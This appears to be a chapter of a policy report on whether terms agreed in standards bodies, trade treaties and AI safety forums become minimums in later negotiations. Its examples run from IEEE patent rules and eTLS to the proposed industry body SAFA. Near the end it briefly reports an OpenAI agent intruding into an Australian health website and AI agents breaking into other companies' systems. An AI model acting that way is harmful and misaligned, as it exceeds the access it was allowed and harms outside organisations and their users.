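A committee began drafting firmer terms in 2013, published four drafts and received 680 comments. The final text passed the patent committee by three votes to two, the Standards Board 14 to 5 and the Board of Governors 9 to 3. Hesse (2015), then acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote that the department did not intend to challenge the text. The IEEE adopted it in February 2015.

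The new text restricted injunctions, the court orders that keep a product off the market. A patent owner that had promised reasonable rates could seek one only if the manufacturer refused to take part in a court case over the terms or to obey the result, including the result of a first appeal. The text also defined a reasonable rate as one that excluded any value an invention gained merely from being in the standard. The rate was meant to reflect what the invention added to the smallest saleable product that used it, which might be a $3 chip inside a $600 phone. A 1% royalty is three cents on the chip and $6 on the phone. The parties can adjust the percentage to make up the difference, but owners worried that courts would start from the chip and set a much lower royalty.

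| Subject | Before 2015 | 2015 text | Since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunctions | Not addressed | Only against a manufacturer that shuns a court case on terms or disobeys the result, after a first appeal | Still barred against willing licensees, but owners need not wait for an appeal |
| Smallest saleable product as the basis for royalties | Not addressed | Recommended | No longer recommended |
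| Earlier licences signed under threat of an injunction | Not addressed | Left out of the recommended comparisons | May be considered |
| Licences for makers of components | Not spelled out | Required | Required |

### Owners decline to sign

InterDigital, a company that develops and licenses wireless technology, refused within weeks. Its chief executive explained why in a trade magazine article, *Why We Disagree with the IEEE's Patent Policy* (Merritt, 2015), writing that the company would stop submitting the IEEE's letters and offer its own assurances case by case. *Righting the Course*, a PYMNTS article by a critic of the policy, reported that other major patent owners also refused, that fewer letters were submitted, and that work on one Wi-Fi standard slowed.

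The most often cited number comes from the Justice Department's second letter, sent in 2020 under a new administration. According to the passage quoted in JD Supra's *Is this what awaits?*, negative letters made up 77% of all Wi-Fi letters in a period that began in January 2016. The article notes that the department's letter cites research by the article's author, another critic of the policy, so the department and the author are not independent sources.

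The same critic later reported on JD Supra that 75% of those who sent letters in 2021 had rejected the 2015 policy. That figure appears to come from only 24 letters. In the first quarter, 14 of 15 letters promised licences on the terms that applied before 2015. Over roughly the next two quarters, the IEEE accepted nine letters, of which three were negative and one used the old terms. That makes 18 of 24, or 75%, but 15 of those 18 owners still promised to license at reasonable rates under the earlier policy, and only three declined to promise anything.

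Counting letters has other weaknesses. An owner with a thousand patents and an owner with one can each send a single letter, while a determined objector can send a new one for every amendment to the standard. A negative letter also doesn't mean the owner will refuse to license, as InterDigital's offer of separate assurances shows. The counts are good evidence that many owners disliked the terms, but much weaker evidence that manufacturers lost access to the technology.

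The refusals had some effect outside the IEEE. The American National Standards Institute declined to approve two of the Wi-Fi standards, 802.11ah and 802.11ai, as American National Standards, according to another JD Supra article. However, the IEEE kept publishing Wi-Fi standards, including 802.11ax (the basis of Wi-Fi 6) in 2021.

People also disagreed about what the refusals showed about the policy. Delrahim (2020), who ran the antitrust division when it sent the second letter, thought the policy might be discouraging participation and innovation. The blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2020) accused him of praising flexibility and freedom of contract only when they led to results he liked. The blog had a point, since the IEEE is a private body that chose its own terms and let owners turn them down. Delrahim also wrote that the policy forbade parties from citing licences signed under threat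 of an injunction, but Hesse quotes IEEE guidance that the policy "does not prevent consideration of any other licensing agreements".

### Did other standards bodies follow?

Hesse did not expect other standards bodies to adopt the IEEE's patent policy. Her letter said that no single policy was likely to suit all of them and that variety could be useful. ETSI, whose standards underlie mobile phones, kept a general promise of fair and reasonable terms and had no rule on injunctions comparable to the IEEE's. In late 2020, critics of the IEEE still described its policy as unlike those of other standards bodies.

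The 2015 terms had more influence on officials than on other standards bodies. Delrahim complained that people around the world had mistaken the department's decision not to sue for an endorsement. In a 2017 decision against the chip designer Qualcomm, South Korea's competition authority claimed the department's support for the injunction rule. A 2019 policy report for the European Commission called the 2015 letter and others like it "soft precedent" for standards bodies. Delrahim wanted to discredit these uses, but he cited the documents. They show a term gaining authority because a government had reviewed it and chosen not to challenge it, not because patent owners had accepted it.

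The department's own position did not last either. In April 2021, under President Biden, it reclassified Delrahim's letter as "advocacy", which seemed to restore the 2015 letter, according to Haas and Singh (2023).

The IEEE's Board of Governors changed the policy again on 30 September 2022, this time without objections (IEEE, 2022), and the new terms took effect on 1 January 2023. Comparative Patent Remedies' *IEEE Amends Its Patent Policy, Effective January 1* (2022) described them as a partial retreat, because patent owners still may not seek injunctions against willing licensees. According to IPWatchdog (2022), the important change was that negotiators could now use licences obtained under threat of an injunction as evidence of a fair rate.

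A column in Competition Policy International (2023) took the opposite view, calling the changes minor in substance but likely to create uncertainty. It said the IEEE still recognised the smallest saleable product as an appropriate basis for royalties. This fits the other accounts if the IEEE now treats it as one acceptable basis among several. In December 2022, IPWatchdog's *The Top U.S. FRAND / RAND Licensing Developments of 2022* said it was too early to know how patent owners would respond.

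Under the test this report applies to every case, the 2015 text did not become a floor for other standards bodies. It was expected to spread by example, because once a leading body had defined "reasonable", others could point to its definition. But the owners of the most important patents had never accepted that definition, so negotiators elsewhere could not hold them to it. The IEEE's majority could rewrite the form, but owners could decline to sign it and still keep their seats in the working groups. Hesse had relied on this freedom in concluding that the policy was unlikely to harm competition. The 15 owners who chose the old terms in 2021 conceded no more than the earlier policy required.

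Part of the IEEE's 2015 text did survive the retreat. The bar on injunctions against willing licensees remains, in a weaker form that nobody on the board opposed. But on Hesse's reading of the cases, American courts already seldom granted such injunctions to patent owners who had promised reasonable rates. The bar may have lasted because it changed little for them in the United States.

### TLS 1.3 and the banks' request

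The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, maintains Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Under older versions, a bank could give its monitoring equipment a copy of a server's long-term key and read the traffic entering its own data centre. In TLS 1.3, published in 2018, the two sides create fresh keys for each connection so that someone who later steals the long-term key can't decrypt old recordings. This change also stopped banks from using the long-term key to read their incoming traffic.

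BITS, a technology group for the financial industry, asked the IETF for a version that would keep inspection possible. According to the digital-rights group EFF, only servers would have to change, and the connection would look the same to a customer's browser as the secure version. The IETF discussed the proposal at length and declined it because of the risks. BITS then took it to ETSI, which had begun related work in 2017.

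ETSI published its variant in October 2018 under the name "eTLS". ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) warned that companies unable to inspect TLS 1.3 might block it, which would push users back to older and less secure protocols. ETSI's announcement that autumn also cited compliance, troubleshooting and attack detection, and described eTLS as made by industry for industry. It was plainly addressed to companies that run data centres (ETSI, 2018). These needs are real. A bank that can't see what leaves its network, for example, will find it harder to notice a thief copying customer records.

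The IETF's objection was about whom the protocol protects. Moriarty and Rescorla (2017), in *IETF Security Area Director Concerns with McTLS*, had already written to ETSI about an earlier design. They said that the IETF was committed to end-to-end security, whereas ETSI's work aimed to enable monitoring by third parties. They added that people who relied on TLS would expect end-to-end security but might unknowingly get a protocol that allowed monitoring, and formally asked ETSI to change the name.

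ETSI replied in August 2017 that it did not plan to use the name TLS except when referring to the IETF's own standards. Fourteen months later it published eTLS. In December the IETF (2018) sent a second letter, signed by Benjamin Kaduk and Eric Rescorla, that quoted ETSI's reply. Kaduk and Rescorla accepted that ordinary TLS 1.3 browsers could connect to servers using the variant, but argued that reusing a server key broke the assumptions behind TLS 1.3 and made the variant a different protocol that needed a different name. They also objected to the fixed web address that ETSI had chosen for transferring keys, because a website's owner is supposed to control its addresses.

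ETSI (2019) defended the variant but agreed to rename it Enterprise Transport Security and said it would register a web address under the IETF's rules. It did not withdraw the standard or change the reused key. EFF reports that ETSI had meanwhile asked NIST to delay new guidance on TLS 1.3 and recommend eTLS instead.

### What the refusal could and could not stop

The IETF's refusal did not bind ETSI. The evidence is unusually clear, because the same industry group took much the same request to ETSI after losing at the IETF, and the IETF wrote down its objections. Stephen Farrell, a computer scientist in Dublin, complained on a mailing list that ETSI was taking up proposals that had failed at the IETF because they were insecure (Farrell (2018), in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*). ETSI answered that its members had different needs, and it had no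 duty to follow the IETF's judgement.

The change of forum was worthwhile because the variant worked with existing browsers, so a bank needed only to change its own servers. If the variant had needed a new kind of browser, the banks would still have had to persuade the browser makers, many of whose engineers work on standards at the IETF. A party can get around a refusal more easily when it can use the alternative without anyone else's help.

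The refusal still protected the IETF's own text. TLS 1.3 has no inspection feature, so a company that wants one has to adopt something else and, since 2019, use a different name for it. The correspondence about the name does show a small floor. ETSI made a specific promise in 2017, and the IETF treated it as the minimum it would accept when the next text appeared. In its second reply, ETSI didn't mention the promise and said only that it wanted to avoid confusion. The IETF also claimed copyright and control over changes to TLS, which gave ETSI another reason to give way. Even so, the letters show the IETF citing ETSI's earlier concession against it, and ETSI then complying.

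### How much trade treaties copy

Trade negotiators copy one another's texts far more than either of these standards bodies did. A preferential trade agreement lowers trade barriers between its members, usually two countries or a country and a bloc such as the EU. In 2008 Canada signed one with Peru that contained annexes labelled as Colombia's schedule. Canada was also negotiating with Colombia and signed an agreement with it a week later, so someone had evidently pasted the wrong pages into the Peru agreement.

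Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, used that slip to introduce a much larger test. They compared each of 211 English-language agreements between two parties, signed between 1954 and 2009, with those signed earlier or in the same year. Their software counted any run of five or more identical words as a match. They made 22,351 comparisons and recorded the share of each agreement's text that also appeared in the agreement it overlapped with most.

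The average overlap was 58% and the median 69%. Six agreements shared more than 95% of their text with a single other agreement, and two of those shared 99%. Changing what counted as a match moved the average by at most ten percentage points. In nearly all the cases with the most overlap, one party had reused its own text. For example, Albania's 2003 agreements with Moldova and with Bosnia and Herzegovina are almost identical. Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019) reprints the abstract of the later published version, which covers several hundred agreements, at least a hundred of which take 80% or more of their content from one earlier treaty.

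How much copying a study finds depends on whether it measures an agreement's closest match or its average overlap with all the others. Kim (2015) also looked for copied and pasted text, by comparing pairs drawn from 416 agreements. Suppose a new agreement copies 90% of its text from one of its 200 predecessors and shares nothing with the rest. Its closest match is 90%, but its average across the 200 pairs is 0.45%. Negotiators can therefore copy heavily from one source without agreements worldwide converging on a common text.

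### Convenience or power?

Allee and Elsig offered several explanations for the reuse. A strong party might be imposing its terms, wording might have an advantage because it was already in an earlier agreement, or busy officials might be saving time. Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, tried to separate the effects of convenience and power. They studied 348 agreements adopted between 1989 and 2009, of which 135 had clauses on labour rights and 107 on the environment.

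The team broke each clause into overlapping five-word sequences and scored the similarity of the resulting lists from 0 to 1. If two clauses each contain ten different sequences and share six, their score is 0.6. Clauses on labour principles in American agreements with Jordan and with Central America, signed five years apart, scored 0.65. They counted two agreements as linked when their clauses scored at least 0.5. About 5% of all pairs of labour clauses were linked, compared with 2% of pairs of full texts and under 1% of pairs of environmental clauses.

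A statistical model of these links estimated what made copying more likely. If two agreements had no party in common, the odds of a link were about 80% lower for labour clauses and 88% lower for environmental ones. Clauses that already had many links tended to gain more. Having rich countries on both sides of a comparison made no clear difference. Peacock and colleagues concluded that governments copy mainly to save effort and reduce uncertainty.

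The evidence that convenience drives copying is stronger than the evidence ruling out power. A party to both treaties may reuse its old text because that is easy or because it can insist on it. To tell these apart, the team tested whether copying was more likely when that party was rich than when it was poorer. For labour clauses, the estimated odds were about 75% higher with a rich party, but the margin of error included no effect. When the team measured power by the size of countries' economies instead of income per person, power did seem to matter for labour clauses. According to the abstract of Allee and Elsig's published version, copying is most common among governments with few resources and among powerful states that want to spread their rules.

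Peacock and colleagues also point out that labour and environmental clauses are often vague and hard to enforce, so powerful states may not have cared enough to insist. Where more was at stake, states could resist treating an earlier clause as a floor. The paper cites reports that when Britain sought new trade deals after leaving the EU, prospective partners asked it to drop the human rights standards in the EU's agreements.

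On the common test, trade treaties are strong evidence that negotiators reuse templates, but poor evidence that earlier concessions become floors. Similarity scores barely reflect how strict a clause is. A clause of 40 different words contains 36 five-word sequences, and replacing "shall" with "may" near the middle changes only five of them. The two versions would still score about 0.86, although one is a duty and the other is optional. Allee and Elsig also removed most annexes before comparing texts because annexes contain long product lists, but those annexes include the tariff schedules, where countries record many of their most important concessions. Copying depends mainly on a party carrying its own text from one negotiation to the next, and the amount of copied text doesn't show whether the concessions were carried over too.

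### When the law carries a concession

A country that accepts a most-favoured-nation clause promises its partner treatment at least as good as it gives any other country, so the partner receives any better terms given elsewhere without anyone having to copy them, argue for them or remember them. Article I of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, signed in 1947 and now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, makes this a general duty among members for trade in goods.

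Suppose a country charges a 10% tariff on all imported bicycles, then agrees to charge Japan 4%. If the country and Brazil are both WTO members and no exception applies, Brazilian bicycles must also enter at 4%, immediately and without conditions, even though Brazil took no part in the talks and offered nothing in return. If the country kept charging Brazil 10%, Brazil could bring a formal complaint. In this case the earlier concession caused the later treatment, because the most-favoured-nation clause requires it.

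The concession becomes a legal floor only for the country that made it. The clause does not oblige Brazil or any third country to cut its own bicycle tariff. It also requires only equal treatment, so if the country raised its tariff on Japanese bicycles back to 10%, it could raise its tariff on Brazilian ones too. To prevent this, each WTO member separately commits to maximum tariffs that it may not exceed without renegotiating. Together, the two rules extend the concession to all members and make it hard to reverse.

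WTO law also has a large exception for free-trade areas and customs unions that remove barriers on substantially all trade between their members. Agreements like those Allee and Elsig studied usually rely on it or on a similar exception for developing countries. If the bicycle tariff fell to 4% under a qualifying free-trade agreement with Japan, the tariff on Brazilian bicycles would stay at 10%. Trade negotiators have therefore copied each other's wording most freely in agreements whose tariff cuts they do not have to extend to other WTO members.

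Investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, often contain their own most-favoured-nation clauses, and these can extend terms from one treaty to another in ways the drafters did not expect. Argentina's treaty with Spain required investors to spend 18 months in the local courts before going to arbitration. In 2000 a tribunal let an Argentine investor, Emilio Maffezini, skip that step because Spain's treaty with Chile did not require it. Later tribunals have disagreed about whether such clauses cover procedure, so an entitlement can be reliably extended from one treaty to another only when the clause clearly defines what it covers.

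A negotiator bound by such a clause knows in advance that any concession to one partner must be extended to all of them, which is the extreme case of Schelling's union bargaining with many employers. The negotiator may respond by conceding less, or by defining the concession so narrowly that hardly anyone else can claim it. In 1904 Germany agreed with Switzerland to lower its duty on large dappled or brown cattle that were raised at least 300 metres above sea level and grazed for at least a month each year above 800 metres. Danish farmers could not qualify, because Denmark's highest hills reach only about 170 metres.

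## How AI safety forums differ from other standards bodies

A most-favoured-nation clause automatically extends a trade concession to other countries. No AI safety forum has such a clause, so terms have to spread by weaker means, and how well those work depends partly on how a forum is set up. Summits, company pledges and accords differ from formal bodies such as ISO and ETSI in at least seven relevant ways. The last column of the table shows how each difference affects whether a term agreed at a summit or in a pledge will hold as a minimum in the next forum.

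| Feature | Formal standards bodies | Summits, pledges and accords | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | National bodies, companies or individuals, under published rules | Whoever the host invites | Helps among the companies invited, hurts for the rest |
| Who decides the text | Members vote, or a chair judges whether they agree | Each company decides whether to sign | Hurts |
| Record of drafts and objections | Members see both; a few bodies publish them | Usually only the final text | Hurts |
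| Wording | Often requirements that someone can check | Mostly principles | Hurts |
| Link to law | Trade law and product law can give a standard legal effect | Very little | Hurts |
| Cost of leaving | Lost compatibility, certificates or sales | Mainly reputation | Hurts |
| Ageing | Reviews every few years | New texts every few months | Works both ways |

### Seats, votes and records

Hosts who want the leading developers invite the same few companies each time, so a company that accepted a term in one forum often has to deal with the next host too. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic sent people to Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026 to launch a set of AI principles, about nine weeks after signing the White House Accord. But if a company wasn't invited, the next negotiator can't hold it to terms it never accepted.

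Voting can produce a standard that some members dislike. An ISO draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it. A company on the losing side may still have to meet the standard when customers ask for it. At a summit, the same company can refuse to sign, which pulls the text towards what the most reluctant participant will accept. The Accord is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring, and leaves out the embedded evaluators that two of its signatories had just endorsed.

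ISO committees log the comments on a draft and the responses to them, so members can cite a rejected request when they negotiate the next standard. By contrast, the principles launched at the palace came out of confidential discussions, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), so if a company asked for a softer clause in October and was refused, later negotiators can't cite that refusal.

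### Wording, exit and age

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that people should develop and use AI "in a manner that is safe". An official who wants to hold a developer to this must first define "safe", which reopens the negotiation.

A formal standard saves the next user that work. In October 2026, Eswatini's national standards authority helped open an AI safety centre that plans to draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and on ISO's guidance on AI risk, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. The authority didn't need to win a concession from anyone. But the standards don't supply all it will need before it can certify a company, which includes validated assessment methods and trained staff.

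The need for compatibility enforces standards like Wi-Fi without a regulator, because a phone that doesn't follow the standard can't connect. It doesn't enforce safety terms, because a model still answers customers' questions if its developer skipped a test for help with biological weapons. A company that leaves a pledge therefore mainly damages its reputation, and the damage may not last. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it has since signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call. Older safety standards have the same weakness, so governments back the ones for toys and lifts with law.

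The measurable terms that are most useful as a minimum also go out of date fastest. Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match the abilities of a model at today's threshold with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the rule would not cover it. A general promise that AI will be safe does not go out of date, but nobody can measure a later text against it. Frequent renegotiation gives governments more chances to tighten a term and developers more chances to withdraw it.

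### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives legal weight to international standards, even though the bodies that write them can't bind anyone. When a government writes a technical regulation, meaning a mandatory rule about a product's characteristics or how it is made, Article 2.4 requires it to use relevant international standards as a basis unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim. If the regulation follows such a standard and serves an accepted aim such as safety, it is presumed under WTO law not to obstruct trade unnecessarily.

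Peru won a case under this rule in 2002. EU law reserved the name "sardines" on tins for one species, found mainly around Europe and North Africa. A standard from the UN's food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, let sellers use the name for Peru's Pacific species too, with a qualifier such as the country of origin. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based its regulation on the Codex standard, and the EU later changed its labelling rules.

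In that case the earlier, voluntary text worked as a ceiling. A government can still adopt a stricter rule, but it risks a complaint that the standard would have been enough. Governments that require more than an ISO standard on red-teaming might one day face the same complaint. However, the agreement covers goods, so it might apply to a robot or a medical device but not to an online chatbot, which looks more like a service.

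AI summit pledges would probably not count as international standards, because the hosts choose who attends. In a dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, Mexico relied on the terms of a regional agreement to protect dolphins. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that these terms were not an international standard, because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

Harmonised standards have a stronger effect within the EU, where anyone who follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the court can interpret it. National governments can object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation.

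The Code of Practice has a weaker version of this effect. Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, developers may rely on the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, but signing it gives them no presumption of compliance.

The legal means of holding companies to their summit pledges are weak. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the Seoul commitments count as best practice, California could ask what a company has done about them, but the company might comply by truthfully saying it has done very little. Under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also treat a broken public promise as deception if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. That gives a company a reason to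 keep its promise or withdraw it openly, but it doesn't oblige other companies to make the same promise.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes work on testing methods and lets members share information about threats and flaws. It doesn't certify developers or punish a member that ignores its advice.

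The three companies now want a stronger body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they planned to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed it was working with the other two and traced the idea to Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind. In July he had called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

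The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Without a similar law, SAFA would lack FINRA's power, and a developer could leave whenever a rule became expensive. SAFA's planners have not set out any enforcement powers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

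According to Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA's proposed tasks are to write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and support outside groups that test models before release. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the federal centre that already does this, lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

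SAFA would also define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice, the task most relevant to floors. The companies that made the commitments would have a large say in how much they require. For example, the Accord includes a promise to hire an external auditor. SAFA might decide that the auditor needs access to training records and three months on site, or that a week of interviews is enough. Either definition could become the accepted meaning of the promise, and governments that wanted more would then have to argue against it.

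The companies had wanted a federal role. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body. The order stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved. Companies outside the core group therefore helped block federal oversight of a body that might later judge their own models.

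李 adds that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA could include them once their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that this would let the largest companies set entry conditions for everyone else. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, but his question about who gets to write the rules is fair. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would solve much, since companies and officials sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution.

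No news outlet seems to have reported a launch by 4 December 2026.

### When rivals agree on terms

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually tolerate joint standards, which can make products safer and easier to compare, but they are less forgiving when competitors use a standard to shut out a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit, which failed by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the leading steel company from antitrust liability.

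Good intentions are not a complete defence. Ten years earlier, a society of engineers had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

Four subscribers to AI services brought a similar complaint against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI) on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The main evidence is that Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.

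The plaintiffs object to what the complaint calls "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but not to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer also argues that private deals between powerful companies would make AI more dangerous. The plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, and three executives publicly backing a rival's essay may show only that they share his views.

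The suit concerns the pace of development, the hardest subject for rivals to discuss without antitrust risk. If five developers agree on how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, each can still compete to pass the test first. If they agree that nobody will release a new model before March, customers immediately lose out on any model that would have been released sooner. A joint testing method is therefore much easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint pause.

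Amodei anticipated this problem and suggested in his essay that the government mediate between the companies or give them a "narrow waiver" for certain safety talks. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

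Existing protections would help SAFA only a little. A 2004 federal law limits the damages that some standards organisations face, but only if they follow open and balanced procedures, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part. FINRA is safer because courts are reluctant to apply antitrust law to conduct that the SEC supervises closely. The failure to get federal oversight may therefore have left SAFA with less legal protection as well as less authority. However, companies can legally lobby together for a stricter law, even if it would hurt a rival. This makes a legislature a safer place than a meeting of developers to agree on a term as costly as a pause.

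### Ten principles at Buckingham Palace

The Dumfries House Principles, launched on 4 December, have almost none of the features that help a term carry over into later negotiations. King Charles III gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran the talks that produced the ten principles. The foundation said it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the principles have no enforcement and no reporting requirement. Citing the BBC, it adds that the companies agreed to the principles but none formally signed them.

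AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* quotes the principles as calling for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design". Another principle, quoted by The National, is that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Developers could not easily object to this, because "proportionate" does not specify how much responsibility they would bear.

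One principle holds that decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care or liberty must remain human, and that the human's part must be more than ceremonial. As reported, it sets no test for what counts as more than ceremonial. Suppose an official approves 400 refusals of care that an AI system has recommended in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, which looks ceremonial. A regulator could set a minimum time or require the official to record reasons. Either requirement could be costly, which would give suppliers of such systems a reason to resist it.

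It is hard to find a concession here. Huang argued in September that each company should be responsible for releasing its products safely, and he opposed a coordinated pause. Reports of the final text mention no pause. The document calls for internationally agreed red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems, which leaves governments with the difficult work of agreeing on those limits.

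The principles may still serve as a template. The King said that they "are not, and could never be, the final word", according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants G20 leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027. If a developer asked for weaker wording there, officials could point to the document it helped to write, though the developer could answer that it never signed it. Even a G20 text would normally bind governments only politically, unless they made it a treaty.

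### Picking a forum or facing them all

Critics of overlapping forums fear that AI developers can go forum shopping, as litigants do when they pick the court most likely to rule in their favour. Meta refused to sign the EU Code but accepted the White House Accord, which no regulator enforces, and the banks that failed to weaken TLS 1.3 at the IETF found ETSI more willing. Large companies can also afford to attend every meeting, while small governments and campaign groups have to choose. Anthropic sent its head of global affairs to Scotland in September and its regional policy leader to the palace in December.

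Companies don't always gain from choosing the most lenient forum. In 2006, Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled how a technology's owner chooses an outside body whose approval will persuade users. An owner with an attractive technology can pick a friendly body, but an owner with a weaker case may need a tougher one because a friendly body's approval wouldn't persuade users. By the same reasoning, a developer whose AI agents have just broken into other companies' systems may get little benefit from a lenient auditor.

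People who favour having many forums argue that governments learn by trying different rules, and that a demand that fails in one place can return in another. On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI companies operating in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the companies would have to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. Developers had already faced each of these demands elsewhere. Repeated pressure may explain why Australia adopted them, but so may an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health website, because the government released a review of it the same day. The intrusion explains the interest in incident reports better than the duty to publish frameworks.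 The government did not provide a draft law, thresholds or a start date, so nobody can yet say whether Australia's terms will be stricter than those elsewhere.

The argument from experiment also depends on someone recording the results. Comparing New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day deadline could be useful if both states published how many reports they received and how often an early report prevented harm. The Dumfries House Principles will provide little evidence, because no company has to report what it did to follow them.

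Which view is right depends largely on whether a developer can choose between the forums or must satisfy all of them. A company can sign the mildest voluntary text and point to it when others ask for more. Laws usually apply together, so a developer subject to both New York's and California's rules needs staff who can report an incident within New York's 72-hour limit, even if California allows longer. Preemption and broad deemed-compliance rules would let one set of terms replace the others, which is why developers have lobbied hard for them.
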